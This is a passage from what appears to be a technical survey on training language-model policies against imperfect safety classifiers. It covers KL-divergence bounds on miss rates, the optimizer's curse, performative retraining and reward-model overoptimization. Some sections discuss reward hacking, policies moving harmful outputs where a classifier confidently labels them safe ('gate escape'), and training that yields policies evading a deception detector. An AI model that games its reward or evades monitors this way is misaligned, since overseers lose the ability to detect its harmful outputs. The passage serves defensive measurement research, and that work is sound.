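Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic because the score rises without limit while the true value stays near that of the reference policy. But these policies can raise the miss rate only slightly. The last one differs from the reference policy in about one output in 10,000, so it can add at most 0.01 percentage points. The theorem also requires unbounded scores, and many safety classifiers output a probability between 0 and 1. Bounded scores rule out this failure, but they can still mislead, as in the earlier example, where all scores were between 0 and 1.

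Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the average true value grows without limit as η approaches zero. They doubt that errors are independent in practice, and give an example in which they are not. True values follow a standard normal distribution. Mediocre outputs, those with true values between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs have no error. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting true value as 0. It should be 1, because the best mediocre outputs need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score, but the gain is still limited.

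Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. If true value and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, each extra point of score changes the expected true value by:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This is positive whenever the true value varies more than the error. But with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 it is −0.25, so higher scores indicate worse outputs even though both tails are light. In another of their examples, the errors have a heavy tail and are largest for the worst outputs, and selection drives the true value to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors have the heaviest tail on the worst outputs, and the true value falls without limit even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value. A safety classifier might behave similarly if its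 training data contain few examples of the most harmful text.

Feedback from users can also produce this pattern. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose test underestimates how much past recommendations shape what a user asks for. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the test score correlated at 0.8 with the true score. But the setting with the best test score had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539.

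Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that developers should limit optimization as a matter of principle, for example by stopping training early. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can know the tail of the errors or predict when further optimization will start to do harm. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions, and their claim that harm is a plausible default goes beyond what the theorems prove. A developer may also not need to predict the turning point, because people who label outputs during training can detect a gradual decline before release.

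### Measuring with evidence that the optimizer never sees

As a precaution, the developer usually keeps human labels or a second classifier out of the optimization and uses them only to measure the result. As before, if 3,000 labelled outputs of the new policy contain no misses, the developer can be 95% confident that the policy's miss rate is below 0.1%.

That calculation applies to a single test of a single policy. Suppose the developer has several candidate policies, labels 3,000 outputs from each, and deploys one whose sample has no misses. A policy with a true miss rate of 0.1% passes this test 5% of the time. If all the candidates have that rate, the chance that at least one passes is 40% with ten candidates and over 99% with 100.

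By the union bound, the chance that at least one of k tests goes wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances, so the developer can keep the overall chance of error to at most 5% by allowing each test a 5%/k chance. Each candidate then needs about ln(k/0.05)/0.001 labels, all without a miss.

| Candidate policies | Labels per candidate | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 5,300 | 53,000 |
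| 100 | 7,600 | 760,000 |

The number of labels needed per candidate grows slowly as candidates are added, but the total is large because each policy needs labels for its own outputs. A developer can use fewer labels by choosing a policy with a rougher measure and then testing only that one on 3,000 fresh outputs. If it fails and the developer tries another, the second policy counts as another candidate.

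The optimizer's curse also affects the winner's estimated miss rate. Suppose 100 policies all have a miss rate of 1% and the developer labels 10,000 outputs from each, giving a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a classical result that the largest of k independent standard normal values averages at most √(2 ln k), or about 3.0 for k = 100. The exact average is about 2.5, so the lowest estimate will typically be near 0.75%.

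Reusing a set of labels to test successive classifiers can require a much larger set. A developer might test 100 versions of a classifier on the same labelled outputs, with each result influencing the next version. Even if the developer learns only whether each version passed or failed, there are about 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of results, and each could lead to a different classifier. A union bound over all these classifiers requires about 72,000 labels instead of 7,600. If the developer stops at the first pass, 7,600 labels are still enough, because every earlier version must have failed, which leaves only 100 possible classifiers.

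A second classifier is cheaper than human labels but has misses of its own. Suppose it detects nine of the ten misses in the running example. If training makes all ten equally more common, until 51.5% of outputs are misses, the second classifier will flag about 46% of outputs and the developer will notice. But suppose there are ten candidate policies, each favouring a different miss after training. A developer who picks the policy with the fewest flags will deploy the one that favours the miss neither classifier detects. More samples won't help, because the union bound covers only sampling error.

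The developer could instead use the second classifier in training. The survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback recommends averaging several reward models, or lowering the score where the reward model is uncertain. Either may produce a safer policy, but a classifier that helped train the policy can no longer measure it independently.

### How much the worst cases matter

The theorems about regret show that every method has a bad case, but not whether any particular classifier resembles it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that average squared error may not be the tightest measure of a score's quality, so their bounds may be conservative.

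Real errors may also be hard to reach. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched adversarially for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. The best text they found was so improbable under the reference language model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference and gain less than 0.03 in average score. Selecting high-scoring outputs from the reference policy would raise the average score far more at the same KL. This is encouraging, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores don't guarantee that errors are independent of true value.

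More careful optimization can avoid some of the failures. Huang and colleagues propose a selection method that penalizes χ² divergence from the reference policy. It achieves the best possible regret in their framework, up to constant factors, and past some point, drawing more samples doesn't make its results worse. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that even plain best-of-n is optimal if the aim is to win comparisons and the developer chooses n well. It still fails if n is too large, so the paper adds a regularized version. Both approaches require the developer to choose how strongly to regularize, and the best choice depends on how large the classifier's errors are.

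The developer can also adapt the classifier to the new policy without collecting new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains the reward model on its original data, weighted by density ratios. Part of the paper's error bound is proportional to the largest weight divided by the square root of the number of labelled comparisons. Each comparison involves two responses, so its weight is the product of two density ratios. If each ratio can reach 10, the weight can reach 100, and keeping that part of the bound unchanged takes 10,000 times as many comparisons.

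A cap on the density ratio gives the most complete protection. The bound it sets holds however heavy the tails of the errors are and whether or not the errors depend on the true value, even against an optimizer that knows everything the classifier misses. But the cap must allow for such an optimizer, so it may forbid much harmless training to prevent a policy that ordinary training would never find.

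## The first question: how strongly a policy reacts to a small change in the classifier

In the third view, the adversary produces only the highest-scoring outputs, even if their lead is small, so a slight change in the classifier can replace all of its outputs at once. In the second view, the proof that retraining converges assumes that small changes in the classifier cause only small changes in the data. Real policies fall somewhere between these two cases, depending mostly on how the developer trains them.

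### Exact maximizers

Suppose a safe output scores 0.501, a miss scores 0.500 and everything else scores less. A policy that maximizes the score exactly always produces the safe output. If retraining the classifier swaps the two scores, the policy then always produces the miss. No score has changed by more than 0.001, but the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 1, the largest possible. The average score is still 0.501, so someone looking only at the scores could not tell that the miss rate has gone from 0 to 100%.

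Xu (2025) proved in *The Policy Cliff* that such jumps can occur whenever several outputs tie for the best score. If the policy divides its probability equally among k tied outputs, an arbitrarily small change in the scores can move (k − 1)/k of that probability, which is at least half. When one output scores strictly highest, an exact maximizer doesn't react to small enough changes. For example, if the best output leads by 0.01, changing each score by less than 0.005 doesn't affect the policy.

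But near-ties among texts are hard to avoid. If a million outputs have scores spread randomly between 0 and 1, the top two scores are typically about a millionth apart. Xu argues that ties are common in reasoning tasks, where many chains of reasoning lead to the same correct answer.

A cap on the density ratio doesn't prevent these jumps. Suppose the reference policy produces the safe output half the time and the miss half the time, and the developer uses best-of-10 selection. The resulting policy produces the safe output 99.9% of the time before the swap and the miss 99.9% of the time after it, although neither output is ever more than twice as likely as under the reference policy. The cap limits how far a policy can move from the reference policy, but two policies within that limit can still differ greatly from each other.

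### Policies with a KL penalty

A KL penalty makes the reaction gradual. At the optimum, each output's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/η). Suppose retraining changes every score by at most δ. The probability of a set of outputs rises most if all scores in the set rise by δ and all others fall by δ, which multiplies the odds of the set by exp(2δ/η). If its probability was p, the new probability p′ satisfies:

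p′/(1 − p′) = exp(2δ/η) × p/(1 − p)

The increase is largest when p = 1/(1 + exp(δ/η)), in which case p′ = 1 − p. The total variation can't exceed this largest increase, so:

total variation ≤ tanh(δ/(2η)) ≤ δ/(2η)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x), is close to x when x is small and never exceeds 1. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.05. In the worst case, a set of outputs grows from 47.5% to 52.5% of the total.

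Published results support this calculation. Xu proved the simpler bound, δ/(2η), for a policy that is rewarded for randomness rather than penalized for distance. This treats the whole response as a single action. The tanh version follows from a sharp bound in Cohen and Fausti (2023), *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*. The Hilbert metric between two distributions is the logarithm of the product of their largest density ratios in each direction, and here it is at most 2δ/η.

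If we measure the distance between two classifiers by their largest difference in score, the sensitivity L is therefore at most 1/(2η). The table compares this bound with the cap that the same penalty puts on the density ratio when scores lie between 0 and 1.

| η | Upper bound on L | Largest movement if no score changes by more than 0.01 | Cap on the density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.7 |
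| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0% | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5.0% | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 46% | 3 × 10⁴³ |

The bound on L falls below 1, the limit in Mahrous and Di Pietro's theorems, only when η exceeds 0.5. The convergence condition for neural networks puts a similar lower limit on η. For small changes in the classifier, the chi-squared divergence between two such policies is at most about the average squared change in score divided by η². If the loss is squared error, and scores and labels lie between 0 and 1, the condition then requires η to be above about 1, even in the idealized case where averaging two models always gives another model in the class.

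At that strength, no output can become more than 2.7 times as likely as before, so a miss rate of 0.1% could rise to at most 0.27%. The settings that ensure retraining settles therefore also keep the policy close enough to the reference policy for the first view's guarantee to be useful. A developer who wants the policy to move much further has to hope that retraining settles even though these conditions aren't met.

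There is some basis for this hope, because 1/(2η) is only an upper bound. For small changes, the distribution moves by about the average absolute deviation of the score change from its mean, divided by 2η. Adding 0.01 to every score therefore has no effect. Adding 0.01 to the scores of 1% of the policy's outputs moves the distribution by about 0.1% when η = 0.1, a fiftieth of the bound. The rate of rare misses also rises less than the total variation bound alone would allow. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, no output becomes more than 1.22 times as likely, so a miss rate of 0.1% rises to at most 0.122%, not to 5.1%.

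However, δ is the largest change in any score, including the scores of outputs that nobody has tested. Retraining is supposed to change some scores a lot. If it lowers the score of a known miss from 0.95 to 0.05, δ is at least 0.9 and the bound is almost 1. If that miss made up 2% of the policy's outputs and no other score changed, the distribution would move by only 2%. But retraining a neural network on a few examples can also change the scores of other outputs, and the bound doesn't rule out a large shift if one of those scores rises sharply.

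The safety classifier may supply only part of the reward. Xu treats training with several reward models as maximizing a weighted average of their scores. If the safety classifier has weight w, a change of δ in its score changes the average by wδ, and the bound on L becomes w/(2η). A low weight makes the policy less sensitive to the classifier's scores, whether they are right or wrong.

### Accept or reject

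Many developers turn the score into a verdict and give the policy a reward of 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one. If every score shifts by 0.01, most verdicts stay the same, but the reward changes by 1 for any output that crosses the threshold. Then δ = 1 in the formula, and with η = 0.1 the bound is 0.9999. A better estimate depends on how many outputs lie close to the threshold.

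Mahrous and Di Pietro work through this for a bank that grants a loan to anyone whose credit score exceeds a cutoff. Suppose a loan changes the probability of default by λ, and the density of scores is at most B. Moving the cutoff by d then changes at most a share Bd of decisions and moves the data by at most λBd, so L is at most λB. With λ = 0.2 and B = 3, moving the cutoff by 0.01 changes at most 3% of decisions and moves the data by at most 0.6%.

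This example qualifies Farina and Perdomo's point that thresholds make the data react discontinuously. Each applicant's outcome jumps at the cutoff, but the population's distribution changes gradually unless many applicants have the same score. A language model can easily produce many outputs with the same score. For example, if a policy answers a prompt with the same refusal 80% of the time, all of those refusals cross the threshold together.

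For the policy to change little, the share of outputs near the threshold also has to be small compared with the share that the classifier accepts. Suppose the classifier accepts one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses to a difficult prompt, and another one in 1,000 falls short of the threshold by at most 0.01. Lowering the threshold by 0.01 changes the verdict on only 0.1% of the reference policy's responses. But with η = 0.1, training makes each accepted response about 22,000 times as likely relative to the rejected ones, so the newly accepted responses make up about 49% of the new policy's outputs.

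### Agents who pay to change their features

The literature on strategic classification assumes a more gradual reaction. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, credit the term to Hardt and colleagues (2016). In a common version, which Mahrous and Di Pietro use, a linear classifier with parameters θ gives a person with features x the score θ·x. The person can change their features to x′ at a cost of c times the squared distance, and chooses x′ to maximize:

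θ·x′ − c‖x′ − x‖²

Setting the slope to zero gives x′ = x + θ/(2c). If the classifier's parameters change by a distance d, everyone moves by d/(2c), so the sensitivity in Wasserstein distance is 1/(2c). The coefficient c has the same role as η in the bound for a KL penalty.

Mahrous and Di Pietro then conclude that the sensitivity in total variation is also small when features are hard to change. This doesn't always follow. Suppose everyone starts with the same features and a change in the classifier moves them all by 0.01. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01, but the total variation is 1 because the old and new distributions don't overlap. If a single feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, the same movement gives a total variation of 0.38, and with a standard deviation of 1 it gives 0.004.

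For a single feature whose density has one peak of height B, L is at most B/(2c). The missing condition is therefore that people are spread out, which is also what made the loan example work. The gap doesn't affect the paper's theorems, which take L as given, but a developer who estimated L from c alone could wrongly believe that a guarantee applied.

The choice of distance matters even more for text. If a policy starts to reword every answer slightly, the Wasserstein distance between its old and new outputs is small, as long as the developer counts similar texts as close together. The total variation distance can still reach its maximum, even if the new answers are exactly as safe as the old ones.

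### Is training from human feedback sensitive?

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) apply these ideas to language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer repeatedly collects preferences between the policy's outputs, retrains the reward model on those preferences and trains the policy again. In an appendix, they describe this cycle as performative prediction, where the reward model is the deployed model and the optimized policy's outputs are the data that result from deploying it.

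According to the appendix, the distribution map is "generally not ε-sensitive" when the developer trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, because small changes in the reward model can lead to large changes in the optimal policy. If so, the theorem that retraining converges doesn't apply.

Wolf and colleagues argue this briefly and don't measure it. Their argument is correct for an exact maximizer without a penalty, but they use a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001. The exact optimum of their objective can therefore move by at most 1/(2 × 0.0001), or 5,000, per unit change in score. This limit means the optimal policy can't jump, but it is too loose to help. A change of 0.0001 in the scores could move 46% of the distribution, and a change of 0.001 could move almost all of it. Their conclusion seems right in practice, at least as a statement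 about what anyone can guarantee.

The value of 0.0001 means little without the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score and η by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. The reward models in this study have no fixed range, so their coefficient isn't directly comparable with those in the table. If their scores spanned ten units, 0.0001 would correspond to 0.00001 for scores between 0 and 1.

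The formula also describes the exact optimum, which PPO may not reach. Some policies in the study moved more than 200 nats from their starting point. At 200 nats the penalty is only 0.02 points of reward, so the number of training steps probably limited the policies more than the penalty did. Stopping early can make a policy less sensitive, because it may not have time to find the highest-scoring output. But small differences early in training can also grow over thousands of steps. We can't tell from the formula which effect is larger.

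### When the score reacts to the policy

In a cycle of retraining, the policy reacts to the classifier and the retrained classifier reacts to the policy. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studied cycles in which a policy is retrained as the rewards and the rules of the environment change in response to it. One of their examples is a self-driving car that changes how pedestrians behave. For a policy trained against a safety classifier, the changing reward would be the retrained classifier's score.

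They prove that a stable policy exists if the environment reacts gradually, but repeatedly finding the best policy might not lead to it. They therefore subtract a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squares of the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. Repeated optimization then converges if:

λ > 12 S^1.5 × (2ε_r + 5S × ε_p) / (1 − discount)⁴

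S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the rules, and the discount is the weight of each step relative to the one before. A strong enough penalty therefore restores convergence for any finite sensitivity. But with only ten states, a discount of 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and ε_p = 0, λ has to exceed about 76,000. With a penalty that large, rewards between 0 and 1 would have almost no effect on the policy. The penalty also changes the goal, so the resulting policy is only approximately stable for the original rewards.

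A language model's states are all the partial texts it could have written, so a condition that grows with the number of states is useless for it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of features. This is a step towards handling larger problems, but it is unclear whether any manageable set of features would make a retrained safety classifier's score linear.

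The same reasoning gives a simpler condition for a KL-penalized policy. Suppose retraining changes no score by more than Rt when the policy's outputs move by a total variation of t. One cycle then multiplies any difference between two classifiers by at most R/(2η), so the process settles if η is greater than R/2. With η = 0.1, R must be below 0.2, so replacing 1% of the data must change every score by less than 0.002. A classifier that learns to reject a new kind of miss from a few examples would violate this condition. The developer wants the classifier to learn quickly from new misses, but that makes the cycle harder to stabilize.

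### Starting from the last policy

In the standard theory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. This is true if the developer restarts from the reference policy in every round. If each round starts from the previous round's policy instead, the data can also depend on earlier classifiers.

Brown and colleagues give an example where this dependence stops retraining from settling. Without history, a prediction of θ leads to an outcome of 1 + εθ and, as in the video example, retraining settles whenever ε is below 1. With history, the outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome. Retraining sets θ equal to d, so each new prediction is 1 + 2εθ, and retraining settles only if ε is below one half. With ε = 0.6, the predictions approach 2.5 without history, but with history they go 1, 2.2, 3.6, 5.4 and keep growing.

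How strongly a policy reacts depends heavily on which earlier policy the KL penalty refers to. If the penalty measures distance from the reference policy and training reaches the exact optimum, the starting point makes no difference. In the version Wolf and colleagues describe for continued training, the penalty measures distance from the policy at the start of each round. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by exp(score/η) again, so k rounds against the same classifier produce the same policy as one round with a coefficient of η/k. With η = 0.5, five rounds raise the cap on the density ratio from 7.4 to 22,000 and the bound on L from 1 to 5. After enough rounds, the policy behaves like an exact maximizer, even though the penalty in each round looks strong.

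Brown and colleagues analyse a remedy they call delayed retraining, in which the developer keeps the same classifier until the data stop changing. This suits people who learn about a new classifier at different speeds, such as users testing an updated filter. With a policy whose penalty moves as the policy changes, however, the data may not settle until the policy produces only the highest-scoring outputs. Restarting from the reference policy avoids this problem and was the most robust choice in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

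### How to measure the reaction

These calculations give worst cases, but a developer can measure the sensitivity of an actual training recipe by training policies against slightly different classifiers and comparing their outputs. Xu reports perturbation experiments with several reward models as support for the theory of sudden jumps. For a safety classifier, the developer could change 1% of the training labels, add a small fixed error to the scores, or use successive versions of the same product, such as the two versions of Jev.

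The developer should train several policies against each classifier, using different random seeds. Lee and colleagues' two runs with the same recipe ended so far apart that a similar gap between policies trained against two different classifiers could not be attributed to the classifiers. The developer should compare the average distance between policies trained against different classifiers with the average distance between policies trained against the same one.

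Total variation between two policies is easy to estimate because the developer can calculate the probability each policy gives to an output. The developer samples outputs from one policy, divides each output's probability under the other policy by its probability under the first, subtracts this ratio from 1, replaces negative results with zero and takes the average. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is at most half a percentage point. For long texts, however, any two training runs may have a total variation close to 1 because of harmless differences in wording, so the developer also needs to compare miss rates. Reliably distinguishing a miss rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 24,000 labelled outputs from each policy.

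The most informative test would repeat this with smaller and smaller changes to the classifier. If the extra distance between policies shrinks in proportion to the change, the second view's assumption is reasonable for that recipe, and the slope of distance against change estimates the recipe's sensitivity. If the distance stays large until the change is almost zero, retraining may still settle, but the theorems give no reason to expect it. The result would apply only to changes like those tested, because a different change of the same size might raise the score of a miss that none of the policies had found.

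## The second question: how far optimization moves a policy, and whether the classifier fails within that distance

The first view is useful only if a policy can gain most of the benefit of optimization before the bounds on its miss rate become too loose. If the miss rate m is 0.1% under the reference policy, a KL divergence of 0.014 nats from that policy guarantees that misses stay below 1% of outputs, and 0.36 nats keeps them below 10%. At ln(1/m), or 6.9 nats, the bound allows every output to be a miss. Researchers have measured how far optimized policies move and how much they gain, though mostly with reward models for general quality rather than safety classifiers.

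### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the stage at which a learned score still rises while true quality falls. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

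The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the initial benefit of optimization, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors erode that benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then found that it held up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats.

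Under this formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Larger proxies had a smaller β. If α stays the same, halving β doubles the maximum gain and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. More training data also improved the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the pattern was less regular. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy five times as large gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL.

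The best-of-n curve flattens well before its peak, which favours the first view. Suppose the peak is at 6 nats and the original miss rate is 0.1%. The last column gives the bound on misses implied by the number of samples.

| n | KL (nats) | Share of the highest gain | Ceiling on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 73% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 100% | 63% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 92% | 100% |

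A developer could therefore get almost three quarters of the gain while keeping misses at or below 1%. A developer who knew only the KL would have to stop at 0.014 nats to guarantee the same limit, which gives 9% of the gain. Raising the limit to 10% would increase that to only 43%.

Reinforcement learning is harder to fit within such limits, because it used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare optimization methods. In their experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL. It had the same effect as stopping early, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

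*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

These curves show average quality, which can keep improving while a rare failure becomes ten times as common. The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgement. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected "A sponge" and best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado. Best-of-30,000 selected a sentence about potholes, and the gold model scored it higher than "A sponge".

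### How much optimization the labels can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move when its reward model has learned from a limited number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, the true values of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that the average gain is at most:

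σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, about 2pM of the covered responses are relevant to it. The policy has no information about the others, so it can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. Increasing the KL divergence beyond roughly ln(2pM) nats can't improve on that choice. Ten times as much data therefore extends the useful distance by only 2.3 nats.

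To test how the gain depends on the amount of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n selection with up to 8,192 samples. The highest gain grew linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. This is strong evidence that returns to more data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because ln M fitted about as well as its square root for the smallest proxy.

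The distance at which the KL bound becomes uninformative grows at the same rate. If none of N labelled outputs is a miss, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/N, which gives a budget of ln(N/3) nats. If the developer collects as many safety labels as comparisons, using all the information in the comparisons would move the policy to about the edge of the budget or slightly past it when p is close to 1. When p is small, the useful distance is shorter. The gain in this model grows with the square root of KL, so a policy that moves a quarter of the useful distance can achieve about half the gain.

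### When distance is a poor guide

Keeping a policy close to the reference policy protects against the classifier's errors only if those errors are rare near the reference policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes this point while comparing three ways to optimize a system: changing its weights, selecting among its samples and rewriting its prompt. The paper uses mathematical examples and published results rather than new experiments with language models.

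A policy can move further from the reference policy than another does and still have its value overstated by less. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to choose any of three worthless outputs, and the scorer wrongly gives the second a score of 1. A policy that shifts probability towards the first output can have a KL of 0.280 nats while the scorer overstates its value by only 0.15. Another policy shifts probability towards the second output and has a KL of only 0.013 nats, but the scorer overstates its value by 0.4.

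A larger example has five outputs and two different scorers. The first scorer's errors favour two rare, poor outputs. Under selection, the average true value rises from 0.31 to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the policy increasingly produces one of these outputs. The second scorer's largest error is on a worthless output that already makes up half of the reference policy's outputs. Selection against this scorer lowers the average true value from the start. A policy that always produces this worthless output has a KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, compared with 5.3 nats for a policy that always produces the output that becomes dominant in the first case.

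Wahi also gives a general bound. If the scorer's error always lies within some range, the average error can change by at most the width of that range times √(KL/2). The bound applies to all three methods if the developer measures the change in outputs. Limiting the number of prompt edits is not enough, because a single new line can change most of the outputs. In a production system that Wahi describes, one revised prompt raised the pass rate for matching a judge's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

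A developer with access to output probabilities could still apply the first view's bounds to a new prompt by treating the model with the old prompt as the reference policy and the model with the new prompt as the optimized policy.

### A failure that was common from the start

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on a poor reward. They rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, whether or not the answers were correct. They trained the model on 476 yes-or-no legal questions and tested it on 320 others, drawn from 16 tasks.

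| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |

Accuracy fell mainly because most responses no longer contained an answer. The instructions put the answer on the last line, but responses were limited to 256 tokens and the reward for length encouraged the model to use the full limit, so many answers may have been cut off. Of the roughly 35 answers that remained, about 66% were correct, compared with 56% before training, but this is too small a sample to establish whether training preserved the model's legal reasoning. Sahoo and Shenk also ran the training only once. They had designed a separate score to detect responses that merely looked expert, but it relied on the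 same three features and rose along with the reward.

Accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions fell early, from 50% at step 15 of 476 to 33% at step 45. The logged KL values at these steps were 0.00093 and 0.00725 nats. If these were totals for whole responses, the square-root bound above would allow true accuracy to differ by at most about 8 percentage points between the two steps. The measured fall of 17 points suggests that the values are averages per token, although a sample of 84 questions leaves considerable room for chance. In that case, multiplying the step 45 value by the length of a response gives a total of roughly 1 to 2 nats.

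That is well below 6.9 nats, but the 6.9-nat budget applies to a failure that occurs once in 1,000 outputs. Here, half of the original responses were already wrong or had no answer, so the budget is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the result is consistent with the first view's bounds. It shows how quickly a reward can fail when it ignores the property that matters, but it is weak evidence about a classifier that detects most unsafe outputs.

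### Safety classifiers as rewards

Lee and colleagues' runs provide more direct evidence because their reward came from a working safety classifier. They were concerned about "gate escape", in which training moves harmful outputs to where the classifier confidently labels them safe. A developer can send uncertain cases to a second judge, but that judge wouldn't see these outputs because the classifier isn't uncertain about them.

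Training against the classifier appears to have worked in Lee and colleagues' main Llama run, where confident misses became rarer, although the harm labels came from other classifiers. They propose checks to run before and during training, and again whenever the classifier changes.

Independent labels also need a clear definition of failure, because a policy can lower its miss rate by refusing everything. For models that respond to images, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a large judge model, not used in training, that sees the image, the request, its risk level and a reference response. Under the judge's instructions, a correct refusal of a risky request doesn't count as exploiting the reward. A further test scores outputs from before and after training with the training reward, to check whether it mainly rewards outputs that exploit it.

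A 2026 study of deception detectors used in training found that training produced honest policies when the KL regularization and the detector penalty were strong enough, and policies that evaded the detector otherwise. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the training setup. None of these results establishes a safe distance for a different classifier.

### Reported distances and the budget

The next table compares KL values from these experiments with the budget. The third column is calculated from the KL alone, assuming a miss rate of 0.1% under the reference policy. The last column gives the value of that miss rate below which the KL bound rules out a policy that produces only misses.

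| Policy | KL (nats) | Ceiling on misses | Original miss rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and Shenk, step 45 (estimated) | 1 to 2 | 22% to 39% | 1 in 3 to 1 in 7 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 | 90% | 1 in 370 |
| Best-of-8,192, the most that Aouad and colleagues used | 8.0 | 100% | 1 in 3,000 |
| Best-of-60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues used | 10.0 | 100% | 1 in 22,000 |
| Furthest policies of Wolf and colleagues | over 200 | 100% | 1 in 10⁸⁷ |

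A developer could demonstrate a miss rate below 1 in 22,000 with about 66,000 labelled outputs, none of them a miss. But at 10 nats, this would rule out only the most extreme policy, one whose outputs are all misses. Guaranteeing at most 10% misses at that distance using the KL divergence alone would require an original miss rate below about 10⁻⁴⁵. For best-of-60,000, the bound based on the number of samples requires a rate of about 1 in 570,000, which is demanding but not absurd. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such alternative bound unless the developer also limits its density ratios.

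If the policy exceeds the budget, the KL bound no longer gives a useful limit on misses, but the classifier may still work. Part of the KL divergence comes from a change in the proportion of outputs that are misses, and the rest comes from changes within the misses and within the other outputs. The bound covers the worst case, in which the outputs within each group don't change and all of the divergence comes from producing more misses.

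In practice, almost all of the movement may be harmless. If the miss rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, that change contributes only 0.0004 nats. In Lee and colleagues' main run, the fall in confident misses accounts for 0.004 nats, however far the policy moved in other ways. Changes in wording and length can easily add up to hundreds of nats over a long response. A policy that gives every prompt the same harmless reply could be far beyond the budget and have no misses.

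A policy beyond the budget might therefore be safer or much less safe than the reference policy. The developer can't tell which from the original test without reweighting its results by the density ratios of individual outputs. At such distances, reweighting often leaves too small an effective sample, and the developer then needs labels for the new policy's outputs.

### Detecting a shift without new labels

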